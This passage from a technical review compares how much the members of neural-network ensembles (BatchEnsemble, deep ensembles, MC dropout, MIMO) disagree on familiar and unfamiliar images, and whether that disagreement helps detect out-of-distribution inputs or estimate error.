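| Single network | 97.72% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
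| Deep ensemble | 98.53% | 0.044 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BatchEnsemble | 98.65% | 0.050 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Snapshot | 97.15% | 0.105 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| MIMO | 96.63% | 0.106 | 1.25 | 1.2 | about 1 |

BatchEnsemble's lead over the deep ensemble is about one image in 800, so the two are best treated as equal. The lead was larger in the first version, which didn't tune the learning rates, at 98.79% to 98.12%. Some of BatchEnsemble's gain over the single network may come from longer training, since it trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and the single network for 200. Training a single network for 300 epochs would have measured this effect.

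The first version ranks the ensemble types by their diversity on known parts and on unfamiliar ones, which were three kinds of fork. On known parts, MIMO members disagreed least, followed by BatchEnsemble members, and members of the deep and snapshot ensembles disagreed slightly more. On the forks, BatchEnsemble members disagreed most, closely followed by those of the deep ensemble. Snapshot members generally disagreed much less, apart from a few early copies, and MIMO members disagreed least. BatchEnsemble also had the highest $\mathrm{DQ}_1$, just ahead of the deep ensemble, and MIMO had the lowest.

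MIMO scores low partly because it has fewer members, which reduces the maximum possible disagreement with the averaged model. But in the final experiment, a four-member MIMO had a much worse $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ than the three-member one, at almost the same accuracy. The tuned probability of repeating an image across the inputs was 0.8 for four members and 0.3 for three. This difference is a more likely cause of the worse score than the number of members, since an extra member should have raised the score slightly.

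Thuy and Benoit show the diversities only as points on plots, which allow a rough estimate of their size. In the final experiment, the axis for $\mathrm{DQ}_4$ ends near 0.20. With an ID diversity of 0.02, a $\mathrm{DQ}_4$ of 0.20 corresponds to an OOD diversity of about 0.19 and a $\mathrm{DQ}_1$ of about 0.32. So even in the best ensemble, a member disagreed with the averaged label on only about one in five OOD images. If eight confident members chose labels at random, a member would disagree with the averaged label on more than half of the images.

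The first version describes diversity on the forks as "orders of magnitude higher" than on known parts. This can't be literally true for the deep ensemble. The single network's error rate was 3.39% and the ensemble's was 1.88%, so if the members were as accurate as the single network, their ID diversity was at least 1.5%, and a hundred times that is more than 100%. By the same reasoning, the deep ensemble's ratio of OOD to ID diversity in the final experiment is at most about 23.

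Thuy and Benoit got the same ranking of ensemble types with $\beta$ set to 0.25, 1 and 4. This check is weaker than it seems, because even when $\beta$ is 0.25, one point of OOD diversity counts as much as 1.7 points of ID diversity at diversities of 0.02 and 0.19.

BatchEnsemble also did well when the system could pass uncertain images to a person. In the first version, accuracy on the accepted images at strict thresholds reached only 40% for the single network and 80% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble beat the deep ensemble at every threshold, and MIMO fell between the deep ensemble and the single network. The snapshot ensemble came close to the deep ensemble despite its low diversity, because each member's predictions on the forks were uncertain. In the final experiment, deep ensembles and BatchEnsembles with four members were 5 to 8 points worse at strict thresholds than those with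 eight. Their accuracy on known parts was nearly the same, so a designer who chose the number of members by ID accuracy alone would miss the difference.

Thuy and Benoit compared the resources each ensemble needs using a score in which training time counts for 70%, prediction time for 20% and stored weights for 10%. With the figures in the table, BatchEnsemble needs 1.4 times the resources of a single network, the snapshot ensemble 3.7 times and the deep ensemble 10 times. On this evidence, BatchEnsemble is clearly the best choice.

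### BatchEnsemble members that barely differ

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members in every ensemble and five runs of each ensemble type. They measured JSD on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, on the same images under the heaviest corruption, and on the SVHN house numbers. They used the averaged model's top-class probability to detect the house numbers as OOD.

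| Type | JSD, CIFAR-10 | JSD, corrupted | JSD, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | FPR@95, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | – | 0.893 | 31.8% |
| MC dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.884 | 32.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.924 | 19.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 29.7% |

BatchEnsemble's detection performance was indistinguishable from the single network's, given intervals of about ±0.02 on both AUROC figures. Its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.1% for the single network and 95.2% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's members gave almost identical probabilities on the corrupted images, even though its predictions were wrong 45% of the time.

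From CIFAR-10 to SVHN, JSD rises by 0.240 for the deep ensemble, 0.100 for MC dropout and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. A ratio of OOD to ID diversity would hide these differences, because dividing JSD on SVHN by JSD on CIFAR-10 gives 7.5, 5.5 and 5.0, which makes the three look broadly similar. BatchEnsemble's ratio is also very imprecise. Its JSD on CIFAR-10 is printed as 0.002 and could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, which alone allows ratios from about 4 to 7.

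By contrast, MC dropout had a JSD that rose from 0.022 on familiar images to 0.122 on house numbers, as designers want, but MC dropout detected the house numbers no better than the single network did. This result warrants caution because the detection score was the top-class probability, so the experiment doesn't show how well JSD itself would have separated the two sets. Zamyatin and colleagues also describe switching dropout on only at test time, which means the network was not trained with units missing.

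Zamyatin and colleagues also tried a variant of BatchEnsemble that rescales the weights inside each small filter of a convolutional layer, instead of the layer's whole channels (its feature maps). This raised JSD on house numbers to 0.043, still about a third of MC dropout's, but AUROC rose to 0.911 and FPR@95 fell to 23.1%. The variant was less accurate on familiar images, at 93.1%. Across these ensemble types, more diversity didn't reliably go with better detection.

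To look for the cause in a simpler setting, the same researchers trained small fully connected networks on the MNIST digits. They measured pairwise label disagreement on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and photographs of clothing. BatchEnsemble members hardly ever disagreed on any of the three sets, whereas deep ensemble members often did. The BatchEnsemble members' weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.)

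The savings were also smaller. BatchEnsemble needed 11.2 million weights, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble. But it took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network, because each training image passed through the network four times, once per member. Thuy and Benoit also repeated their images, on the same model of graphics card, but their network, LeNet-5, is so small that the card probably had capacity to spare.

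### Explaining the conflict

Zamyatin and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect low diversity from BatchEnsemble. Dividing one member's weights by another's, entry by entry, must give a matrix of rank one, which is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. BatchEnsemble can therefore reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights open to a deep ensemble. This is true, but it applies equally to Thuy and Benoit's BatchEnsemble, which had the highest OOD diversity of any type in their first version. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) also found more pairwise disagreement in networks that learn a probability distribution over such columns and rows than in BatchEnsemble, at equal or better accuracy, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank-one form alone therefore doesn't keep diversity as low as BatchEnsemble's.

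The diversity measure and the number of members are also unlikely explanations. The MNIST study used the same measure as Thuy and Benoit, label disagreement, and the disagreement was still near zero. Thuy and Benoit's four-member BatchEnsemble performed about as well as their four-member deep ensemble.

Neither network size nor training length explains well why Zamyatin and colleagues got weaker results than the original paper, although they favour scale as the explanation. They point out that Wen and colleagues used a wider and deeper network and trained it for up to 375 epochs. But that network, a 32-layer ResNet with four times the usual number of filters, has only about 7.4 million weights, fewer than ResNet-18. Among the smallest networks, the MNIST networks had about 53,000 weights and LeNet-5 about 81,000, and they gave opposite results. Epoch counts are also a poor guide to training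 length. Thuy and Benoit's 300 epochs amount to fewer than 5,000 weight updates, because their dataset was small and their batches large, while Zamyatin and colleagues' 75 epochs amount to about 29,000.

The network's size relative to the difficulty of the task could still matter. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a variant of BatchEnsemble whose members also learn their own regularisation settings. This variant was more diverse than plain BatchEnsemble. On CIFAR-100, its disagreement divided by the error rate was 0.159 with ResNet-20, a small network, and 0.996 with a much larger one. But the vectors started from a wider spread of values in the larger network, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

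The studies in the main conflict also used different starting values. Thuy and Benoit set every entry of the vectors to +1 or −1 at random, as the original paper recommends. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so only about 2% were negative. In a typical network, a unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Multiplying that input by a positive number changes how strongly the unit responds to the same images, while a negative number makes it respond to the images for which it previously output zero. Random signs therefore make the members start out much more varied. The cosine similarity between two members' initial weights is about 0 with random signs and about $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$ with the normal distribution.

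Starting values can't be the whole explanation, though. If the MNIST members started at about 0.64 and finished near 1, training made them more similar. Wenzel and colleagues also used normally distributed starting values, but their BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 had a corrected disagreement of 0.789, which is clearly below the deep ensemble's 1.393 but far from zero. Even so, its accuracy was only 92.9%, against 92.7% for a single network, and its log loss was slightly worse. Both studies found that BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network on CIFAR-10.

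The amount of training data is the explanation that best fits the results. Wen and colleagues trained ensembles of four on all of CIFAR-10 and on subsets of it. With the full dataset, BatchEnsemble members were less diverse than deep ensemble members, but with half the data or less they were about equally diverse. The accuracies follow the same pattern.

| Training images | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
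|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95.22% | 95.61% | 96.09% |
| 25,000 | 92.20% | 92.93% | 93.01% |
| 10,000 | 82.32% | 86.08% | 86.17% |
| 5,000 | 69.37% | 76.75% | 76.77% |

BatchEnsemble achieved less than half of the deep ensemble's gain over a single network when trained on the full dataset, but nearly all of it when trained on 5,000 images. Thuy and Benoit had 1,020 training images of each part, while Zamyatin and colleagues had about 5,000 of each class for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for MNIST. Wen and colleagues explain that the weights stay close to their starting values when there is little data, so the members keep their initial differences. If so, the amount of data and the starting values interact, since random signs give the members more differences to keep.

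Even on the full dataset, studies still disagree about BatchEnsemble. Wen and colleagues found it more diverse than MC dropout, while Zamyatin and colleagues found its JSD 11 times lower than MC dropout's. Random signs may explain the difference, and so may the way training images were assigned. The original BatchEnsemble divided each batch among its members, so each learned from different images at any one step, while Zamyatin and colleagues gave every member the same images.

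An experiment could separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the starting values by training ResNet-18 BatchEnsembles with each kind of starting value on 5,000 and on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a deep ensemble on each dataset for comparison. The number of weight updates should stay fixed, so that less data doesn't also mean less training. If starting values are the main cause, random signs will raise diversity on both datasets. If the amount of data is the main cause, BatchEnsemble will approach the deep ensemble's diversity on 5,000 images with either kind of starting value. If both are needed, the only diverse BatchEnsemble will be the one with random signs trained on 5,000 images. With four members per ensemble and five runs of each combination, the experiment would take about 33 hours on one graphics card at the training times that Zamyatin and colleagues report.

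## Testing whether diversity adds to the members' own uncertainty

Although its members rarely disagreed, Thuy and Benoit's snapshot ensemble rejected unfamiliar parts almost as well as their deep ensemble because each member was unsure about the forks. So high OOD diversity alone doesn't show whether diversity detects anything that the members' own uncertainty would miss.

Diversity tends to rise with the members' own uncertainty. When a member gives two classes nearly equal probability, a small change in those probabilities can change its predicted label, so different random initializations cause more disagreement on images where each member is uncertain. If the OOD set contains more such images than the ID set, its diversity will be higher, even if diversity is the same on OOD and ID images with equal member uncertainty.

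Suppose the members are either sure or unsure about an image, and that JSD depends only on which of the two it is.

| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Share on which members are sure | 90% | 40% |
| Share on which members are unsure | 10% | 60% |
| JSD when members are sure | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| JSD when members are unsure | 0.20 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Average JSD | 0.029 bits | 0.124 bits |

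Average diversity is more than four times as high on the unfamiliar images. But JSD adds no information once the members' own uncertainty is known, and a single network's entropy might flag the same images with a fraction of the compute.

### Comparing images with equal member uncertainty

The remedy is to compare ID and OOD diversity only among images on which the members are equally unsure. Abe and colleagues did this in four steps:

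1. For every image in both test sets, calculate member uncertainty and diversity, using two measures that add up to total uncertainty. They used the quadratic uncertainty $1-\sum_k p(k)^2$ with the variance, then repeated the test with entropy and JSD.
2. For each test set separately, fit a smooth curve $g(u)$ that gives the average diversity at each level $u$ of member uncertainty.
3. Calculate the gap between the two curves as a share of the ID curve:

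$$d = \frac{\sum_u \left[g_{\text{OOD}}(u) - g_{\text{ID}}(u)\right]}{\sum_u g_{\text{ID}}(u)}$$

4. Pool the images, shuffle them into two artificial sets and recalculate $d$. After 100 shuffles, the share that gave a larger gap than the real sets is the p-value.

In the example above, $d$ is 0. The reason to care about $d$ is that the evidence an image provides splits into two factors. If $u$ is its member uncertainty and $v$ its diversity, then

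$$\frac{p(u,v \mid \text{OOD})}{p(u,v \mid \text{ID})} = \frac{p(u \mid \text{OOD})}{p(u \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(v \mid u, \text{OOD})}{p(v \mid u, \text{ID})}$$

If the last factor is always 1, the best detector given both quantities uses only member uncertainty. Comparing averages, as the curves do, is a weaker test than comparing whole distributions, so the researchers also plotted the distributions and found them very similar. The gap $d$ weights every level of uncertainty equally, including levels where the ID set has few images and the curve is least reliable.

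The test used ensembles of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and corrupted images. Before matching, diversity was higher on the OOD sets, as in earlier work. After matching, the difference was around 1% in the main examples and very small in most other cases. The exceptions, such as one architecture on images with the heaviest random noise, followed no consistent pattern across networks and corruptions.

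This is good evidence that diversity adds little on shifted data. It doesn't show whether the same is true for new classes, because all of these OOD sets show objects from the known classes. On shifted data, disagreement should rise and fall with errors, and there is no particular reason to expect more of it on an image that is no harder than a familiar one.

### The comparison with a larger network

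Abe and colleagues also asked whether diversity measures anything that a single network cannot provide. Starting from one ResNet-18, they compared the improvement from averaging four such networks with the improvement from training one wider network. Both methods reached a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 (ID) and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set (OOD). They also helped on largely the same images, with a correlation between the two improvements of 0.81 on the ID set and 0.76 on the OOD set. Since the variance between members equals the ensemble's average improvement in Brier score, they concluded that diversity estimates how much a larger network would help.

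Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, dispute this reading. They reproduced the correlation, then replaced the large network with a second small one and found the same trend. They attribute it to measuring both improvements from the same baseline network. Where that network happens to be wrong, almost any other model of similar quality looks like an improvement.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each model's score on an image is the image's difficulty plus noise that is independent across models. Subtracting the baseline's score removes the difficulty but adds the baseline's noise to both improvements. If all three models have equal noise variance, the improvements correlate at 0.5. If the ensemble and the larger network each have a quarter of the baseline's noise variance, the correlation is 0.8, close to the published figures.

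In control experiments, Abe and colleagues swapped in other ensembles or single networks of similar accuracy and could not tell the resulting patterns apart. This supports the claim that ensembles and larger networks improve on similar images, but it doesn't show that diversity predicts the benefit of size in particular. The objection doesn't affect the matched comparison of ID and OOD diversity, which doesn't depend on this argument.

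The researchers' last test concerned robustness. A single network's accuracy on shifted data follows closely from its ID accuracy, so an ensemble is unusually robust only if it beats that trend. Ensembles did not beat it on error rate, log loss or Brier score, and neither did mixed-architecture ensembles, MC dropout or MIMO. Ensembles had a slight advantage on one calibration measure, on one dataset. An ensemble still does better on shifted data than its own members, but no better than a single network with the same ID accuracy, though such a network can be hard to train.

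### Disagreement as a detector of new classes

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the case that the first study left out. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to separate the ID test images from nine OOD sets that shared no classes with them. The OOD sets ranged from similar ImageNet classes to plants, textures, medical images and random noise.

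One of their scores, energy, needs a definition. If $v_k$ is a network's logit for class $k$, the energy of an image is

$$U = -\log \sum_k \exp(v_k)$$

Energy is low when at least one logit is large, and a high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. Unlike entropy, energy changes when every logit shifts by the same amount. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) give the same probabilities, and so the same entropy, but their energies are about −10 and −4.

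The table gives averages over the nine sets in percent, and FPR@95 for the plants alone.

| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@95, plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0 | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| JSD | 5 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Total uncertainty | 5 | 88.2 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Mean member entropy | 5 | 88.1 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Mean member energy | 5 | 90.2 | 43.4 | 40.1 |

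JSD did worse than the entropy of one network, despite needing five times the compute. Total uncertainty was no better on average than member entropy, and on the plants the added JSD raised FPR@95 by about five points. When Xia and Bouganis compared images with equal member entropy, JSD was similar on ID and OOD data, except on textures, where it was slightly higher. Total uncertainty also beat member entropy on textures. So the pattern from shifted data largely carries over to new classes, at least for this one ensemble.

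Choosing a better score reduced FPR@95 more than adding networks did. Switching from entropy to energy cut a single network's FPR@95 by 14 points, and averaging energy over five networks cut it by four more. But energy did worse than entropy on the set of similar ImageNet classes, where mean member energy had an AUROC of 77.6% and mean member entropy had 79.8%.

### Why JSD falls when every member is unsure

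It seems odd that JSD should do worse than one network's entropy, given that both usually rise on harder images. But JSD is only what remains of total uncertainty, which cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes, after subtracting the mean member entropy $A$. Hence

$$\mathrm{JSD} \le \log_2 K - A$$

With five classes, the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction is at most 2.32 bits. JSD is this entropy minus the members' mean entropy, so if the members' mean entropy is 2 bits, JSD can be at most 0.32 bits.

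With 200 classes this ceiling is much looser. The maximum is 7.64 bits, and the JSD of five members can never exceed 2.32 bits, so the ceiling matters only once mean member entropy passes 5.32 bits. Below that point, JSD is limited by the members' behaviour, since, as Xia and Bouganis put it, members have to disagree confidently. Suppose five members each spread their probability evenly over 16 classes, so that each has an entropy of 4 bits. If the 16 classes are the same for every member, JSD is 0. For JSD to reach 2.32 bits, no two members could share a class. That is unlikely for networks trained on the same photographs, because they tend to treat the same classes as similar.

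In the experiment, the OOD images with the highest member entropy did have low JSD. Their high entropy makes them easy to detect using member entropy, but it also limits how much the members can disagree. A detector based on JSD therefore ranks some of the most obviously unfamiliar images below moderately difficult familiar ones.

JSD was the best score on ImageNet-O, the exception among the nine OOD sets. Its creators took images of new classes and kept those on which a trained ResNet made confident predictions. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members are also confident on these images, so they can contradict one another. They mention a similar finding in machine translation, where disagreement helped detect when models confidently copied unfamiliar text instead of translating it. The result is informative about confident mistakes, but it isn't a fair comparison of the scores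 because the selection removed many of the images that entropy would have caught.

Wang and Wang analyse the extreme version of this situation, in which every member puts all its probability on one class. If a share $q$ of the members is right, the variance of the probability they give to the correct class is

$$q(1-q)$$

This is 0.09 whether 90% or 10% of the members are right, so diversity is low both where nearly all members are right and where nearly all are wrong. In this limit, member uncertainty is zero on every image, so disagreement is the ensemble's only warning sign. The researchers trained 3,000 networks, 100 in each of 30 settings, and their formulas for the limit fitted real ensembles well. But they tested only on ID images, so the fit doesn't show that members stay this confident on new classes, and the ImageNet-200 results suggest that they often don't.

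### Members as separate detectors

If disagreement doesn't make ensembles better at detection, mean member entropy must beat the entropy of one network for another reason. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is itself a detector. One network might be wrongly confident about an image of a spring and another about an image of a gear. Averaging their entropies reduces the effect of each network's errors, so the combined detector makes fewer mistakes than a typical member.

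They support this by rescaling each member's score to a probability that the image is OOD and applying Jensen's inequality, as for class probabilities. The argument is sound for log loss, but it guarantees nothing about FPR@95. It also compares the ensemble only with its average member. Wang and Wang raise the same objection to using Jensen's inequality to explain classification accuracy, because a user could deploy the best member instead.

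On this account, the members still need to make different detection errors so that averaging can cancel them, but they don't need to predict different classes for the same unfamiliar image. Five networks could all label a spring "bolt" and still form a better detector than any one of them, if their levels of doubt vary usefully from image to image.

### Where disagreement does carry information

Diversity need not be redundant with the members' own uncertainty, as Abe and colleagues show with a Gaussian process. This model starts from a distribution over possible functions and uses exact Bayesian inference to narrow it down near the training data. They drew 25 training points between 0 and 5 and tested the model from −5 to 5. The noise variance was $\sin^2(x) + 0.01$, which is the same at $x$ and $-x$. At equal noise, the remaining uncertainty about the function was much higher on the side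 without training data. An ideal Bayesian method therefore passes the test that deep ensembles fail, and Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a Bayesian posterior.

The comparison is not quite fair to ensembles. The Gaussian process was given the noise level, so matching on noise left all the uncertainty from missing knowledge in the other term. With a classifier, a member's entropy can rise on a spring because the spring is unfamiliar, and matching on entropy then removes part of that response before diversity is measured. The test therefore shows whether disagreement adds information beyond the members' entropy, but not that disagreement is insensitive to missing knowledge.

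Exact inference on a toy problem doesn't guarantee success on real data either. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tests networks that predict air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. The researchers trained on fastbacks and used uncertainty to detect two other body styles, notchbacks and estates. Notchbacks resemble fastbacks fairly closely, while estates have a much blunter rear. The Gaussian process here was approximate and worked on features learned by a network.

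| Score | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estates |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of five networks | 0.562 | 0.883 |
| MC dropout disagreement | 0.451 | 0.650 |
| Gaussian process, uncertainty about the function | 0.452 | 0.684 |
| Gaussian process, total uncertainty | 0.514 | 0.719 |

Ensemble disagreement was clearly the best method for recognising estates, but no method could reliably recognise notchbacks. On estates, the ensemble's pressure error grew by 35% while its disagreement grew by only 11%, so disagreement was enough to rank cars but understated how much worse the predictions had become. These networks output a single value at each point with no uncertainty estimate, so the result supports using disagreement when members have no uncertainty estimates of their own. It is not evidence about classifiers that already output probabilities.

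Disagreement can also detect new classes fairly well in image classification. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks' disagreement, measured by JSD, reached an AUROC of 94.8% on house numbers, 90.6% on CIFAR-100 and 88.9% on ImageNet images. Their main comparison covers only measures of epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether member entropy would have done as well. As a rough reference, the top-class probability of a single network reached an AUROC of 88.0% on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, though the training was different.

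The same study suggests that JSD may not be the best measure of disagreement. One alternative takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, then finds the lowest and highest entropy among all predictions within those ranges. The score is the difference between these two entropies. With ordinary deep ensembles, this score raised AUROC from 90.0% to 91.6% on photographs of places and from 90.6% to 91.6% on CIFAR-100. Part of JSD's weakness may therefore come from its formula. The negative results also come from members that were not trained to disagree, so detectors whose members were trained to disagree need to be tested separately.

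### Recognising a shift and finding errors

An alarm on shifted data should also flag the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) compared how well JSD and total uncertainty do this. They imagined reviewers who can check only 10% of a two-class detector's decisions and asked which score would show them more of the detector's errors. The labels stayed fixed, so the choice of score changed only the order of review.

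The study simulates each member's logit as the sum of a signal pointing to the correct class, an error that all members share, and an error specific to that member. In 40% of cases, the "shifted" ones, the member-specific errors can be up to six times as large. The simulation covered ensembles of 3 to 50 members and five levels of extra scatter, for a total of 40 settings, each repeated 200 times. In every setting, JSD caught fewer errors than total uncertainty did, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

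They also prove why extra members don't rescue disagreement. Averaging $M$ members divides the variance of their separate errors by $M$, but leaves the shared error untouched, and disagreement cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the shared error, and $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are those of the members' own errors in ordinary and shifted cases, then for a given average logit, knowing that a case is shifted changes its probability of error by at most

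$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

With the largest scatter they tried ($s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$, $\tau_1 = 1.8$), this is 0.97 for three members, which is no real limit, but only 0.06 for 50. The simulations agree with this. As the ensemble grew from 3 to 50 members at that scatter, JSD's deficit grew from 13 to 57 points. A score that combined the average logit with the scatter in a principled way beat total uncertainty by 3.4 points with three members and by 0.8 with 50. (The proof assumes that the ensemble averages logits, while the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities.)

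This result is less damaging to OOD detection than it first appears. In the same model, the spread of the logits becomes a better indicator of whether an input is shifted as members are added. The spread stops mattering for accuracy because averaging has already cancelled the errors that cause it. The model also assumes that members scatter more on shifted inputs regardless of how ambiguous those inputs are, which is roughly the effect Abe and colleagues looked for in real networks and mostly failed to find. All the simulated shifted inputs belong to known classes.

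### What a high OOD diversity establishes

Two ensembles with the same OOD diversity can differ in whether detecting OOD inputs requires disagreement between members. Suppose each ensemble has four members, and on every unfamiliar image two members predict one class and two predict another. The members make these predictions with low confidence in the first ensemble and high confidence in the second.

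| | Hesitant members | Confident members |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the two classes | 0.52, 0.48 or the reverse | 0.98, 0.02 or the reverse |
| Label disagreement | 50% | 50% |
| Member uncertainty | 0.999 bits | 0.14 bits |
| JSD | 0.001 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |

OODD is 0.5 for both the hesitant and the confident networks, because two of the four members disagree with the averaged label. (An exact tie needs a rule for choosing that label, but either choice leaves two members disagreeing with it.) Any one of the hesitant networks would show the uncertainty by itself, and the other three only improve the average. A single confident network would show no uncertainty, so detecting it in that case requires the ensemble.

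A high OODD means that the label a single network gives an unfamiliar image depends heavily on the network's random start, so that label deserves little trust. Disagreement may still add nothing to the members' own uncertainty, and the ensemble may detect unfamiliar images no better than one network with a good score. In the ImageNet-200 experiment, the energy of one network detected unfamiliar images better than every score computed from the probabilities of all five.

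Neither Abe and colleagues nor Xia and Bouganis tested label disagreement, which may behave differently from JSD. When all members are uncertain between the same classes, JSD falls towards zero but label disagreement can stay high, as with the uncertain members above. Label disagreement could therefore be the better detector, but largely because it tracks member uncertainty more closely. Running the four-step test with label disagreement in place of JSD would show whether it adds any information when member uncertainty is held equal.

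## Whether the two diversities rise and fall together

Designers usually lower ID diversity unintentionally. When they collect more data, train for longer or choose a larger network, the members are right more often on familiar inputs and so agree more. The same changes could also make the members agree more on unfamiliar inputs, which would reduce the OOD diversity needed to raise an alarm.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

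If two networks each misclassify a share $\epsilon$ of familiar images, the share on which they disagree can be anywhere from 0 to $2\epsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that it is close to $\epsilon$ when the networks learn from separate training sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks that share their training data and differ only in their random initialization or the order of the examples, like the members of a deep ensemble.

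They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, varying settings such as width, depth and batch size from pair to pair. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so two networks with a 5% error rate would disagree on about 4% to 5% of familiar images. The two rates were still within about 30% of each other for networks that trained on only 2,000 images and misclassified at least half of the test set.

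The explanation is calibration. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of training runs that predict class $k$ for image $x$. Two independent runs then disagree on $x$ with probability

$$1 - \sum_k q_k(x)^2$$

If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, $q_k(x)$ is also the probability that $k$ is the correct label. A random run is then wrong with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k(x)\,q_k(x)$, which is also the probability that two random runs disagree. Suppose 70% of runs predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog". Two runs disagree 42% of the time. If images with this split show cats 70% of the time and dogs 30%, a random run is also wrong 42% of the time. If they always show cats, it is wrong 30% of the time, and if they always show horses, it is always wrong.

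Jiang and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. Among all image-class pairs where a share $q$ of runs choose that class for the image, the class must be correct in a share $q$ of the pairs. They found that their ensembles roughly met this condition, but they don't prove why. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, and the method was attractive because it needed none.

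The equality also requires independent training runs. BatchEnsemble members can agree on images they get wrong, as they did on corrupted photographs in Zamyatin and colleagues' experiments. Low ID diversity therefore indicates accuracy in a deep ensemble, but not in every ensemble.

Disagreement sometimes still equals error on shifted data. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and tested networks on styles they had not trained on. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error on nine of the 12 changes of style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. On new classes, disagreement must be lower than error, because every prediction is wrong but even members that guess at random sometimes agree.

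### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, asked how a pair's agreement on familiar data relates to its agreement on shifted data. They used at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 for ImageNet, with many different architectures. Let $A$ be the share of images on which two networks predict the same class, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out values close to 0 or 1. On many shifts, the pairs fell almost exactly on a line:

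$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Accuracy also followed a line, with nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. The table gives the fits; $R^2$ is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, agreement | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
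| CIFAR-10.2, new photographs | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

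The line for fog shows what happens to disagreement on shifted images when a designer reduces disagreement on familiar ones.

| Disagreement, familiar | Disagreement, fog | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.0% | 9.0 points | 1.9 |
| 5% | 11.7% | 6.7 points | 2.3 |
| 2% | 6.1% | 4.1 points | 3.0 |

Diversity falls on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, but it falls proportionally faster in-distribution. The difference between the two shrinks while the ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution diversity grows, so whether the ensemble now warns of errors better depends on which measure is used. On these shifts, the fall in diversity does little harm because errors fall nearly in line with it, leaving fewer to detect.

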